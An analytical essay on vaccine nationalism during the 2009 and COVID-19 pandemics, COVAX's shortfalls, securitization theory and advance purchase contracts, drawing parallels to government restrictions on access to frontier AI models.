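# Vaccine nationalism, the shortfalls of COVAX, and what they suggest about access to AI

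## COVAX, vaccine nationalism and securitization: the background

Vaccine nationalism is the practice in which a government secures vaccine for its own population first, through purchases or export restrictions, when there isn't enough for everyone. The term came into wide use during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a handful of rich states reserved most of the early doses. COVAX, which ran from April 2020 to December 2023, was an international scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines and share them among countries. It delivered about half of the 2 billion doses it had planned for 2021. *Best Practices in Global Vaccination Roll-Out to Reduce Health Inequity* (Madani, 2026) reports that by the end of that year, high- and upper-middle-income countries had given at least one dose per person on average, while low-income countries had given one for every 25 people. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite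 the episode, some as a warning about what states do with a scarce and vital technology, and others as a source of mechanisms to copy.

### Vaccine nationalism and the pandemic of 2009

Gruszczynski and Wu (2021), in *Between the High Ideals and Reality*, describe vaccine nationalism as unilateral action by governments to get vaccine to their own people ahead of other countries. Governments usually do this through contracts. A government offers a higher price, or orders before regulators have approved the vaccine and so takes on part of the developer's risk, and in return the developer fills its order first. Because production of a new vaccine is limited, little remains for other countries once the early orders are filled. Governments can do this without intending to harm other countries, and Gruszczynski and Wu doubt that it breaks any rule of international law.

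The behaviour predates the term "vaccine nationalism". Effective combination therapy for HIV arrived in 1996, but for years high prices and demand in rich countries kept it scarce in poor ones. The 2009 influenza pandemic is a closer precedent. Doctors detected the first cases of a new H1N1 strain, "swine flu", in Mexico and California that April, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. By then the United States had ordered more than 600 million doses of vaccine. Bailey, a historian of medicine at Oxford, puts that at between 30 and 60 per cent of what the world was likely to produce.

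At an emergency meeting on 7 July 2009, WHO's vaccine advisers warned that purchase agreements would give a small number of industrialized countries most of the world's H1N1 vaccine supply for the next twelve months, according to the panel's history, *The Strategic Advisory Group of Experts (SAGE) on Immunization*. WHO then cut its supply forecast to 3 billion doses a year, enough for less than half of the world's population at the time, as the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, CIDRAP, reported in *WHO lowers H1N1 vaccine projection, targets some for poor nations*.

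*Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010), written while the 2009 influenza pandemic was still officially under way, found that developed countries had bought virtually all the vaccine that companies could make. Rich countries did not trust one another. Canada gave its contract to a Canadian company because it feared that foreign governments would block exports. Australia told its manufacturer, CSL, to meet domestic needs before shipping anything to the United States. The United States pledged in September 2009 to donate a tenth of its vaccine purchases, but six weeks later, with production running late, it said no donation would leave until every American at risk had access to the vaccine.

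Governments did eventually donate vaccines, but according to Fidler, they agreed to do so only once it required little sacrifice. By then they had learned that the virus was mild and that a single dose would protect an adult, which effectively doubled their stocks.

The donated vaccine also came late, and timing matters as much as quantity. According to *US Public Support for Vaccine Donation to Poorer Countries*, a study of American attitudes during the pandemic, fair access would have required each country to receive vaccine in the same period, in proportion to its share of people at risk, regardless of what it could pay or order in advance. The first doses reached Americans in October 2009. WHO wanted about 200 million doses for 95 developing countries, enough for a tenth of their people. By mid-June 2010 it had shipped 38 million, according to *Donated H1N1 vaccine supplied to 56 countries*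 (CIDRAP, 2010). The final count was a little over 78 million doses to 77 countries by October 2010, two months after WHO had declared the pandemic over (World Health Organization, *Report of the WHO Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) Vaccine Deployment Initiative*, 2012).

The only leverage poor countries had was to withhold virus samples, as Indonesia did in 2007. It refused to send WHO samples of H5N1 bird flu because nobody would guarantee Indonesians access to vaccines that companies developed from them. The dispute led WHO's member states to adopt a framework in 2011 for sharing viruses and benefits, but it covers only influenza, and nothing comparable existed for a new coronavirus.

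Fidler predicted that a more severe pandemic would reinforce the pattern of 2009, because rich governments would value their freedom of action even more when the danger was greater. He therefore called hopes that a crisis would bring a breakthrough "misguided". He was right about the hoarding but perhaps too gloomy about institutions. Within months of the next pandemic's start, governments set up a scheme on a scale nobody had attempted before, though they did not bind themselves to put it first.

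### COVAX: founders, partners and dates

In April 2020 WHO, the European Commission and France launched the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator, through which governments, companies and charities would develop and share tests, treatments and vaccines. COVAX was its vaccine arm. Aurélia Nguyen, who managed COVAX at Gavi, recalls in CEPI's *COVAX* (2025) that the founders wanted to avoid the "terrible failings" of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. This is an insider's recollection, but *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation for Gavi's board, gives the same motive.

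Each partner brought what it already did well, a division of labour that *Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations and the Partnerships of Equitable Vaccine Access* sets out:

- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) backed candidate vaccines. Since 2017 it had been collecting rights in vaccine technologies, and from early 2020 it turned them to COVID-19.
- Gavi, a public-private alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, raised money, negotiated with manufacturers and administered the COVAX Facility, the mechanism through which participating countries pooled their demand.
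- WHO supplied the framework for allocating doses and helped governments to plan their vaccination campaigns.
- UNICEF, the UN children's agency and the world's largest single buyer of vaccines, worked on purchasing, shipping and preparation inside countries. It became a formal partner in 2021.

COVAX aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. That would have been enough to give two doses each to about a billion people, with priority for those at highest risk. Richer members, called self-financing participants, paid for their own doses, while donors paid for doses for 92 lower-income economies through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment (AMC). Rich members could also buy directly from manufacturers, and COVAX's designers knew that many would.

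The main dates run as follows.

- January 2020: Chinese scientists publish the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, and WHO declares an international public health emergency.
- March 2020: WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic. German officials say that the US government has offered CureVac, a German vaccine developer, a large sum for access to its research. Gruszczynski and Wu count this among the early signs of vaccine nationalism.
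- April 2020: The Accelerator starts work, with COVAX as its vaccine arm.
- June 2020: COVAX has its public launch.
- 6 August 2020: WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warns against "vaccine nationalism" in remarks that MediaWell reproduces.
- October 2020: India and South Africa propose a temporary waiver of some international patent rules for COVID-19 products. High-income countries oppose it.
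- December 2020: Britain and the United States begin mass vaccination.
- End of January 2021: The European Union introduces export controls on COVID-19 vaccines.
- 24 February 2021: The first COVAX shipment, 600,000 doses, lands in Ghana. Countries have by then administered more than 210 million doses, half of them, CEPI notes, in just two high-income countries.
- March 2021: India halts vaccine exports, which cuts COVAX off from its most important supplier for the AMC countries.
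- 31 December 2021: COVAX ends the year with just under 1 billion doses delivered.
- Mid-January 2022: Shipments pass 1 billion.
- 31 December 2023: COVAX closes, after delivering nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries.

### Securitization and macrosecuritization

Governments that reserved vaccines for themselves usually defended this as a response to an emergency rather than as ordinary commerce. Political scientists explain the effect of such language with the theory of securitization, the process by which an issue is presented, and accepted, as a threat so grave that it justifies measures outside normal politics. The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Their book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) is its fullest statement.

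Securitization begins when someone with authority, typically a head of government, claims that a "referent object" is in danger. LibreTexts' *The Basics of Securitisation Theory* defines this as the thing under threat, such as a state, a people or an economy. An audience then has to accept the claim. Depending on the country, that audience may be a parliament, the public or a circle of officials. If it accepts, the speaker gains room for emergency measures that it would otherwise resist, such as closed borders, secret contracts or control over private factories. Securitization has only been attempted if the audience does not accept the claim. The Copenhagen School treats the claim as a "speech act", meaning that saying the words is itself an action, as making a promise is. A textbook chapter from E-International Relations sums up the critical use of the theory with the question "Security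 for whom?"

Securitization theory concerns how a danger comes to be treated as grounds for exceptional measures. It applies to real dangers, such as COVID-19, which killed millions of people, as well as to imagined ones.

Kharkevich and Zinovieva (2022), in *"Vaccine Nationalism" As a Great Power Competition*, apply the scheme to the pandemic. Vladimir Putin compared the struggle against the virus to the Soviet Union's war against Nazi Germany, and Benjamin Netanyahu called it a war with an invisible enemy. The referent object in these speeches was the nation. Most countries restricted entry from abroad and controlled exports of medicines and medical equipment. Emmanuel Macron, Xi Jinping and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, instead made humanity the referent object, describing a vaccine as a common good for the whole world. Kharkevich and Zinovieva find that this appeal to humanity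 remained rhetoric. States set no dates or terms for vaccinating the world and tried to reserve as much vaccine as they could.

Kharkevich and Zinovieva explain why the national version won partly through a later extension of the theory. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) observed that most studies of securitization looked at states and their quarrels with one another. For the larger scale, they proposed the concept of macrosecuritization, an overarching threat that organizes the smaller ones beneath it. During the Cold War, for instance, a coup or a famine in a distant country became a matter of Soviet or American advantage. Kharkevich and Zinovieva also list the Crusades and the war on terror, and note that in 2009 Buzan and Wæver thought climate change might become the next overarching threat. In Kharkevich and Zinovieva's view, rivalry between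 great powers did so instead, and the pandemic became a niche threat inside that rivalry. They argue that a vaccine then became a means to prestige and influence as well as a medicine, and that keeping it from others came to look legitimate.

This is a plausible description of how Washington and Beijing talked in 2020, when each blamed the other for the outbreak, but it is weaker as an explanation of vaccine nationalism. Speeches and strategy documents can show how leaders justified a policy, but not whether they would have shared vaccine in a calmer world. The events of 2009 suggest they would not have. Australia put its own orders ahead of those of the United States, a close ally, and Canada feared export bans from friendly governments, all over a virus that turned out to be mild. Scarcity and pressure from voters were enough to cause hoarding without great-power rivalry, though rivalry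 may have made cooperation harder still in 2020.

### Why people concerned with AI cite the case

With AI, the stated reasons for restricting access are rivalry and security. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited national security when he ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for every customer rather than try to sort them by nationality. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, analyses the order as securitization in the Copenhagen sense, in which decisions about who may use such models move from open politics to a small circle of officials. RUSI expects the gap between AI "haves and have-nots" to widen.

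Leicht's essay *Cut Off* (May 2026) explains why the supply of the most capable AI models is limited, even though copying software costs almost nothing. Every answer they produce uses compute, the chips and data centres that run AI systems. Leading developers already have too little of it, so serving one more country means serving someone else less. Leicht also suggests that the US government might make American firms "buyers of first resort". The essay does not compare AI with vaccines, but vaccines were also in limited supply in 2009 and 2021, and the governments of the countries that made them had first claim on them.

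Other writers look to the vaccine story for a model. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* starts from the premise that the gains from advanced AI may not spread widely by default. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to widen access and cites Gavi's bulk contracts with drug companies as a precedent. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, from the Brazilian technology policy institute ITS Rio, likens the vaccine gap of the 1990s to today's gap in compute and considers what an alliance like Gavi could do about it. An international panel, summarized in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, also took from Gavi the lesson that poorer countries should combine their purchasing power.

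Gavi is an attractive example because its childhood vaccination programmes have saved millions of lives. But poor countries have typically waited years for new vaccines, and much of Gavi's work has been bringing them vaccines already used elsewhere. In 2021, it had to buy a new vaccine at the same time as rich countries, many of which were its donors.

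## Why governments put their own populations first

In 2020 leaders in many countries said they were at war with the coronavirus. Kirk and McDonald (2021), in *The Politics of Exceptionalism*, observe that this language often came with calls for emergency measures, such as national lockdowns and wider police powers. But a government can declare an emergency and still send vaccine doses wherever the virus is killing the most people. To put its own citizens first, it also has to define the task as protecting its own population, give officials the money and powers to do that, and postpone sharing until they have finished. The United States did all of this openly in 2020.

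### Operation Warp Speed

President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020. The same month Congress passed the CARES Act, which gave federal agencies more flexibility in contracting, according to GAO, Congress's spending watchdog. On 15 May the administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop, make and distribute vaccines and treatments. GAO notes that the health and defense departments led it jointly. In June the two department heads signed a memorandum setting a goal of quickly getting vaccine to 300 million Americans.

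*Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group* (Hall and Packard, 2022) describes the military's part in the programme. The account is flattering, as Hall and Packard wrote it with the programme's own team and compare the effort to the Manhattan Project, but it is specific about methods. An army general, Gustave Perna, was chief operating officer. Military officers worked inside the factories to clear up delays in equipment and materials. Officials attached priority ratings to key contracts under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that obliges suppliers to fill rated orders before others. Army purchasing staff used "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form of contract meant for research and prototypes. The programme handled contracts worth more than $46 billion in total. Armed US Marshals escorted shipments more than 400 times, and armed federal agents carried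 companies' data to the drug regulator on encrypted hard drives for fear of interception.

Hall and Packard concede that some of this was possible only because the country was responding to an emergency and money was no constraint. That fits securitization theory. But Congress approved the money, and its committees could get the unredacted contracts, so the programme stayed closer to ordinary politics than talk of exceptional measures suggests. Hall and Packard explain the military's role by saying that in April 2020 no other part of the federal government had the necessary planners, logisticians and purchasing staff. The military's involvement therefore doesn't prove that anyone saw the vaccine as a weapon.

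Trump then signed an executive order under which the United States would share vaccine only after all Americans had access to it. Senator Thom Tillis introduced an "America First Vaccine Act" that would have set the same condition for any vaccine developed with US funds. Halabi, Gostin and colleagues (2023) report in *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)* that by March 2021 the government had bought more than a billion doses, all for its own population. By the end of that year the programme had delivered 582 million doses at home and 150 million abroad. Hall and Packard describe the doses sent abroad as "excess".

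Warp Speed also increased the supply of vaccine. The programme backed several vaccine technologies at once and promised to buy the results. In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part Two, with Ezekiel J. Emanuel* (2021), Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania who advised Joe Biden on COVID-19 during the presidential transition, calls it a "necessary precondition" of having enough for the world as well as for Americans. He grants that nationalism may have helped get the programme started. If he is right, the emergency reasoning that put Americans first also helped people in other countries get vaccinated sooner than they otherwise would have.

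### Rivalry between great powers

Kharkevich and Zinovieva argue that great-power rivalry legitimized vaccine nationalism, and they base this claim on how governments ranked the dangers they faced. The United States committed itself to great-power competition in its 2017 security strategy, and Russia complained in its 2015 strategy of American efforts to contain it. In September 2020, António Guterres gave the UN General Assembly a list of the main threats to the world, with geopolitical tension first and the pandemic fourth. Kharkevich and Zinovieva argue that in such a world, the power that vaccinated its people first would expect to come out of the pandemic stronger than its competitors. They treat Russia's registration of the Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, ahead of every other country, as a bid for this kind of leadership. Both work at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university,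 and the Russian government describes world politics in much the same terms.

Rivalry gives states a reason to give vaccine away as well as to hoard it. Kharkevich and Zinovieva themselves describe Xi Jinping's plan to subsidize Chinese vaccines in Asia, Africa and Latin America to strengthen ties with governments there. China and Russia promised doses to dozens of countries before the United States or Europe did, and China became one of the main suppliers to poorer countries in 2021. Emanuel recommended the same approach to Washington. He described vaccine as a form of soft power and called PEPFAR, the American programme that supplies HIV drugs abroad, a "huge soft power win". Rivalry can explain why each power wanted its own vaccine and where some of the exports went, but it does much less to explain why rich countries kept so many doses at home.

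The pattern of winners and losers doesn't fit well either. Kharkevich and Zinovieva recount that in the summer of 2020 the United States bought nearly all of three months' supply of remdesivir, an early COVID-19 drug, leaving its allies Britain and the European Union with almost none. Emmanuel Macron appealed to humanity, but his government joined Germany, Italy and the Netherlands in an "Inclusive Vaccine Alliance" to reserve doses for Europeans. Whether leaders spoke of the nation or of humanity seems to have made little difference to what their governments bought.

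### Voters at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a "two-level game", in which leaders bargain both with other governments and with the people at home whose support they need. With vaccines, the demands of the two levels conflicted. A leader could promise fair shares at an international summit, but voters would judge the government by how soon they got their injections.

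There is plenty of evidence that leaders felt this. Trump was running for re-election and wanted a vaccine before the November vote. Benjamin Netanyahu, also facing an election, dealt personally with Pfizer's chief executive and built a campaign around vaccinating the whole country. In Britain, Boris Johnson's own party was attacking his government over lockdowns, and the government presented the vaccine as the way to end them. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had promised in April 2020 to help get a vaccine to "every single corner of the world". But when member states complained that there was no common plan to buy enough for Europeans, she called and texted the heads of drug companies to secure doses for the EU.

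In April 2021 the health news site STAT reported that most Americans thought they should get vaccine before their country donated any. Emanuel recalls that Biden's advisers discussed sharing vaccine during the transition but concentrated on Americans, almost none of whom had yet had a dose. He does not mention rivalry with China in that account.

Electoral pressure explains why governments rushed to buy vaccines better than it explains why they were reluctant to share them. According to Emanuel, US vaccinations peaked in mid-April 2021 at about 3.3 million a day and later fell below 800,000, while 60 or 70 million doses sat unused in the states. He thought the government was "a bit slow" to share them. By then few American voters were waiting for a first dose, so the delay may have had more to do with fear of another shortage, though a leader who gave doses away and then ran short would have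 lost votes.

### Self-help in a world without a central authority

Shao (2025), in *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?*, argues that because there is no authority above states, nobody can compel a government to share vaccine, or compensate it if it shares and others don't. In such a "self-help system", a phrase Shao takes from the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz, every government will try to vaccinate its own people as early as it can, whatever its ideology. The National Academies, the scientific advisory bodies of the United States, cite game theory work by the economist Michael Kremer showing that in a shortage, governments have powerful incentives to hoard vaccine and ban its export, even though this leaves the world as a whole worse off. Canada's choice of a domestic supplier in 2009 followed the same reasoning.

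The absence of a world government is constant, however, and vaccine nationalism comes and goes. Shao therefore adds three conditions, all of which must hold:

- Vaccine is scarce. Once supply catches up, it becomes an ordinary commodity and the competition subsides, as happened after 2021.
- The disease has grown from a health problem into a matter of national security, so that the government as a whole takes over from the health sector.
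- The disease has become a pandemic. A regional outbreak creates only regional demand.

So Shao's theory is only partly a rival to the security explanation, since securitization is one of its necessary conditions. Shao argues that without securitization, medical professionals would have decided who got vaccine first, by medical criteria. The events of 2009 make this doubtful. Shao says that only a disease with high mortality becomes a security matter, yet rich countries hoarded vaccine that year against an influenza that proved mild. One could reply that nobody knew it was mild when they placed the orders, but that reduces the condition to fear of a dangerous disease, a much weaker requirement than a public and successful claim that national security is at stake.

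Another part of Shao's case is hard to test. In May 2020 leaders of several poorer countries signed an open letter that called for free vaccine for everyone and warned against "near-sighted nationalism". Shao suspects that the signatories were practising vaccine nationalism themselves, because the sharing they proposed would have brought them doses sooner. Shao may be right, but if hoarding and calls for sharing both count as evidence of national self-interest, no behaviour could count against the theory. Shao also overlooks a difference between the two, which is that a rule that sends vaccine first to front-line workers and the most vulnerable can be defended to everyone it affects.

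### Companies and profit

The firms that sold vaccines may have mattered more than the governments that bought them. Halabi and colleagues find that the large vaccine companies sought the highest return, as economic theory predicts for firms owned by shareholders. Rich governments could pay more and pay earlier, so the companies supplied them first. CEPI got better terms on access for poor countries from universities and small biotechnology firms than from large, established manufacturers.

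Profit is certainly part of the explanation, but AstraZeneca put Britain first even without it. Halabi and colleagues call the company the "arguable exception" because it committed early to selling doses without profit, largely at the insistence of its university partners. In May 2020 the British government agreed to pay £84 million for priority access to 100 million doses of the vaccine that AstraZeneca was developing with Oxford University, and the business secretary, Alok Sharma, announced that people in the UK would "get the first access to it". When production fell short early in 2021, the company favoured its British contract, which it had made earlier, over its European one, and the EU threatened to stop vaccine exports to Northern Ireland.

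Commercial motives also cannot explain what governments did with the vaccine once they had it. Companies decided whose orders to fill first, but governments then chose to vaccinate their own healthy young adults before releasing doses for elderly people abroad.

### Denmark and Canada

If war talk and great-power rivalry produced vaccine nationalism, countries with less of both should have shown less of it. Denmark and Canada are reasonable test cases because neither is a great power and both have a reputation for supporting international institutions.

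*International collaboration and diplomacy in Denmark's Covid-19 vaccine strategy* (Fejerskov and Paris, 2025) is based on documents, press coverage and interviews. Denmark bought vaccines mainly through the EU's joint scheme, but it also sought its own deals and tried to start production at home. It eventually donated 10.78 million doses, almost two per resident. Many of these were surplus because Denmark had dropped the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines from its own programme over safety concerns, which it could do because its epidemic was under control. It sold other doses at cost to countries such as Australia and New Zealand. Fejerskov and Paris conclude that even countries with a strong commitment to development aid put health security at home first when supplies are uncertain.

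Canada went further, negotiating options to buy more than ten doses per person. When the procurement minister announced a major deal in August 2020, she said Canada was taking "an aggressive approach" because of "intense global competition" from other buyers. Her stated aim was to vaccinate all Canadians as quickly as possible.

This test is loose because a single announcement does not measure how a government talks. Both countries also imposed emergency restrictions on daily life, so they did securitize the pandemic, but in quieter language. Even so, they show that a government can put its own people first without martial speeches or a great-power rival, as the events of 2009 had already suggested.

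Securitization probably affected the scale and speed of what followed. It is hard to imagine $46 billion in contracts, priority over civilian orders and army officers in private factories without a widely accepted emergency. Leaders who had declared war on the virus may also have found it harder to defend sharing vaccines early. But the evidence doesn't show that securitization caused vaccine nationalism, in the sense that governments would otherwise have shared.

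### How far a government may favour its own residents

Governments had strong reasons to put their own people first, but they may still have been wrong to do so. On 18 January 2021 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned the organization's executive board of a "catastrophic moral failure". His warning rested on the principle from medical ethics that vaccines should go first to those at greatest risk, such as health workers and the old, wherever they live. A country breaks that rule when it vaccinates healthy young adults while nurses elsewhere go without.

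Shao accepts this as medical ethics but denies that it settles the matter. Lockdowns cost people their jobs and schooling, so vaccines were a political good as well as a medical one, and a government's legitimacy depends partly on protecting its citizens' interests. Shao concludes that vaccine nationalism violates no moral principle from the standpoint of political ethics. Shao still wants to end it, because it prolongs pandemics and raises the death toll, but does not expect condemnation to help and notes that no country has apologized. Instead, Shao advises removing one of the three conditions, for instance by helping poorer countries make their own vaccines. That advice may well be sound, but the moral conclusion does not follow from the premises. Every government will favour its own people and has some duty to do so, but this does not settle how much it may take from others.

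*On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021), by Emanuel, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and ten others, rejects two extremes. Radical cosmopolitanism, which gives national borders no moral weight, ignores governments' special duties to their residents. Radical nationalism would let a country return fully to normal life before sending any doses abroad. Emanuel and colleagues cite Peru, which had lost almost 200,000 of its 32.5 million people to COVID-19 by mid-July 2021. A radical nationalist would say that Britain could, and even should, finish restoring ordinary life at home before helping Peru.

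The "fair priority for residents" framework is a middle position. It lets a government keep doses for its residents only as far as it needs them to hold deaths at a non-crisis level while maintaining reasonable public health measures. The benchmark for a non-crisis level is a bad influenza season. In the United States, the severe season of 2017–18 killed about 60,000 people, or 165 a day averaged over the year. In the Carnegie Council interview, Emanuel put the threshold more loosely, at 100 to 150 American deaths a day. Deaths counted toward the threshold include indirect ones, such as those of heart patients who stay away from overwhelmed hospitals. Reasonable measures include masks and better ventilation but not long lockdowns or closed schools. A government may therefore keep doses to end a lockdown safely, but not to spare its residents from wearing masks while people elsewhere are dying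 for lack of vaccine.

Emanuel and colleagues argue that the harm which justifies emergency powers also justifies a government in putting its own residents first. On this reasoning, a country's claim to priority ends once deaths fall to a level it tolerates in ordinary times, because the emergency is then over. Countries do not close schools or borders for influenza, for example, even in a bad year, because they treat that level of death as a normal risk.

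Emanuel and colleagues answer the objection that countries that paid for the research have earned the vaccine. They reply that these countries already get their share first, and that the work was international anyway, since several candidate vaccines used a compound from Chile's quillay tree. They also answer the argument that taxpayers bought the doses, noting that hospitals do not allot scarce livers for transplant by ability to pay.

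Countries that had kept deaths low through hard restrictions are a more difficult case. Australia recorded three COVID-19 deaths between November 2020 and late June 2021, far below any influenza threshold. Emanuel and colleagues still allow such a country to vaccinate enough people to lift its severe restrictions without a rise in deaths. This is fair to Australians, but it weakens the limit. A country with almost no immunity from infection might have to vaccinate most of its adults before it could open safely, and the middle position would then be close to the nationalism it was meant to restrain. New variants also weaken the limit, because a government just below the threshold can always say it needs a reserve for the next wave.

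Even so, the standard is more useful than a general appeal to solidarity, because anyone can check it against published death counts. By this standard, the United States should have started sharing doses well before every American had been offered one, which was the threshold in Trump's executive order. The standard is less useful when governments are deciding what to buy. In mid-2020 no government knew which vaccines would work or how many doses it would take to bring deaths down, so a cautious buyer could justify ordering from every promising manufacturer at once.

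## How advance purchases used up the early supply

Governments reserved doses for their own people mainly through advance purchase agreements, which are orders placed before regulators have approved a vaccine. The United States and Britain signed the first ones in May 2020, for the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine. By the end of that summer, Britain, Canada and the EU countries had ordered enough to cover more than their whole populations, according to the Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Vaccine Purchases*.

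### The terms of an advance purchase agreement

Governments and companies kept most of these contracts confidential, but official auditors could read some of them. For *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022), the European Court of Auditors examined the 11 contracts that the European Commission signed for the EU's member states between August 2020 and November 2021, eight of which were advance purchase agreements. The auditors also compared the EU's terms with those that Britain and the United States obtained.

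The buyer risks part of the money by paying it before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. The EU made more than €2.55 billion in down payments. These counted towards the price of the doses if regulators approved the vaccine, but the EU might not get all the money back if they did not. Britain paid £914 million in advance on five agreements, three of which entitled it to a full or partial refund if the vaccine failed.

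Economists call such payments "push" funding. The alternative, "pull" funding, is a promise to buy at a set price if the vaccine succeeds. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) uses an example to show why push funding can be cheaper. Suppose a factory costs $4 for each dose it can make. A company whose vaccine has a 20 per cent chance of success will build it only if someone promises at least $20 a dose, and a company with a 5 per cent chance needs $80. A government that wants both to build, but can't tell which is which, has to offer both $80. Paying the $4 up front avoids this, although the government loses its money when a vaccine fails.

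A contract usually combines a firm order with an option to buy more. The EU ordered 300 million doses from AstraZeneca, with an option on another 100 million. Its contract with Sanofi and GSK was solely an option on 300 million doses, but the EU still made a down payment. Across all 11 contracts, the firm orders came to 2.4 billion doses and the options to 2.2 billion. An option lets a cautious buyer wait for trial results before committing, but until the buyer decides, the manufacturer cannot safely promise the same doses to anyone else.

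Delivery dates were much less firm than the quantities. Most of the EU's schedules were provisional, and four of its 11 contracts did not make the company liable for late delivery. Some later contracts gave the EU a discount on doses that arrived late. None of Britain's five agreements included penalties for late delivery.

When production falls short, buyers with a priority clause in their contracts are supplied first. Four of Britain's five agreements included such a clause, though one of the clauses covered only doses made in the UK. The United States relied on its priority ratings under the Defense Production Act. None of the EU's eight advance agreements gave it explicit priority if demand exceeded supply. The EU had only the companies' assurance that they had signed no conflicting contracts.

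In the first quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca delivered only 30 million of the 120 million doses it owed the EU. The contract provided no specific remedy, so the Commission sued. In June a Brussels court found that the company had intentionally breached the contract by giving Britain priority instead of using its plants in Oxford and the Netherlands to supply the EU. The court ordered it to deliver 50 million doses by late September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose. Extra deliveries from Pfizer eventually made up the shortfall.

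The last main term is liability. A company that develops a vaccine in a year and supplies it to hundreds of millions of people wants protection in case it harms some of them. American law gave manufacturers immunity from lawsuits over such harm, and Britain agreed to cover their losses. The EU kept its ordinary law, so an injured person could still sue the company, but the member state would pay the compensation and legal costs unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. This term favours rich buyers, because a government's promise to pay unknown damages is only as reliable as its ability to pay them.

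### Doses reserved by early 2021

On 25 January 2021 the Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Weekly COVID Vaccine Research Update* (2021) put confirmed purchases worldwide at 7.2 billion doses. High-income countries, with 16 per cent of the world's people, had bought 4.2 billion of them, or about 60 per cent. Upper-middle-income countries had bought 1.14 billion, COVAX 1.11 billion and lower-middle-income countries 444 million. Low-income countries had 270 million, all from a single purchase the African Union made that month.

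Holdings per person varied even among rich buyers. The Canadian figures come from *Report 9—COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022) by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada. The American total comes from Krishna Udayakumar of the Duke centre, quoted in the Nigerian Tribune article *12 billion doses of different vaccines to be produced by end 2021*.

| Buyer | Doses | Date | Doses per head | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
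| Canada | 414 million | January 2021 | 10.7 | Office of the Auditor General of Canada |
| United Kingdom | 417 million | September 2021 | 6.2 | European Court of Auditors |
| European Union | 1,965 million | End of 2020 | 4.4 | European Court of Auditors |
| United States | 1.2 billion | Early 2021 | 3.6 | Nigerian Tribune |

Most of the vaccines required two doses, so even the United States had enough for nearly twice its population. The totals are not strictly comparable, because the British figure is from later in the year and the Canadian and European ones include options. Without options, the EU's orders at the end of 2020 came to only 2.2 doses per person, about what it needed.

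These numbers also count doses reserved from future production rather than doses delivered. Canada had reserved the most doses per person but could make very little vaccine itself, and the Duke Global Health Innovation Center notes that Canada had received only a fraction of what it had ordered.

### Why one buyer should order too much

A cautious buyer in mid-2020 had reason to order several times what it needed, because any one vaccine might fail. Suppose that five vaccines are in trials and that each has a 50 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. A country that orders from only one of them has a 50 per cent chance of getting no working vaccine. If it orders enough for its whole population from each of the five, it gets no working vaccine only if all five fail, and the chance of that is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 per cent.

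On average 2.5 of the five will succeed, so the country should expect 2.5 times the doses it needs. There is an 81 per cent chance that two or more will succeed and leave it with a surplus. The country accepts this probable surplus to keep the risk of having no vaccine very small.

The real odds of a candidate succeeding looked worse in August 2020, when Ahuja and colleagues estimated them by multiplying four probabilities: that any vaccine against the virus was feasible (0.9), that the broad technology would work (0.8 for established ones, 0.6 for messenger RNA), that the particular variety of that technology would work (0.8), and that the individual candidate would work (0.5 for one in final-stage trials). For a messenger RNA vaccine in final-stage trials, this comes to about 22 per cent.

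Vaccines also tend to fail together because they share risks. If there is a one-in-ten chance that no vaccine works against the virus, a buyer's chance of getting one that works cannot exceed 90 per cent, however many contracts it signs. Adding that risk to the five-vaccine example, while keeping each vaccine's overall chance of success at 50 per cent, lowers the chance of at least one success from 97 to 88 per cent. Buyers could reduce some of the shared risk by choosing vaccines that used different technologies, as the EU, Britain and the United States all did.

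Large orders made sense even for vaccines that were unlikely to succeed, because the pandemic was costing so much. In Ahuja and colleagues' model, the best portfolio for Canada included 21 vaccine candidates, at a cost of $149 a person and with an expected benefit of $719. The best portfolio for the United States included 27, at a cost of $170 a person and with an expected benefit of $923. Half of the American budget would have secured 84 per cent of that benefit, but the other half would still have added $148 of benefit a person for $85. A government that considered only its own residents therefore had no reason to stop at half the budget. The model deals with investment in factory capacity, whereas governments mostly ordered numbers of doses, so it is better evidence for backing many candidates than for ordering by the dose.

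### What the queue did to later buyers

Suppose a manufacturer makes 100 million doses a month and earlier buyers have ordered 600 million. Their orders take up the first six months of output, so a new customer gets its first dose in month seven. If the earlier buyers need only 300 million of those doses and ordered the rest as insurance, the extra orders delay the new customer by three months. The new customer cannot easily avoid the wait by going to another manufacturer, because the same buyers have hedged by ordering there too.

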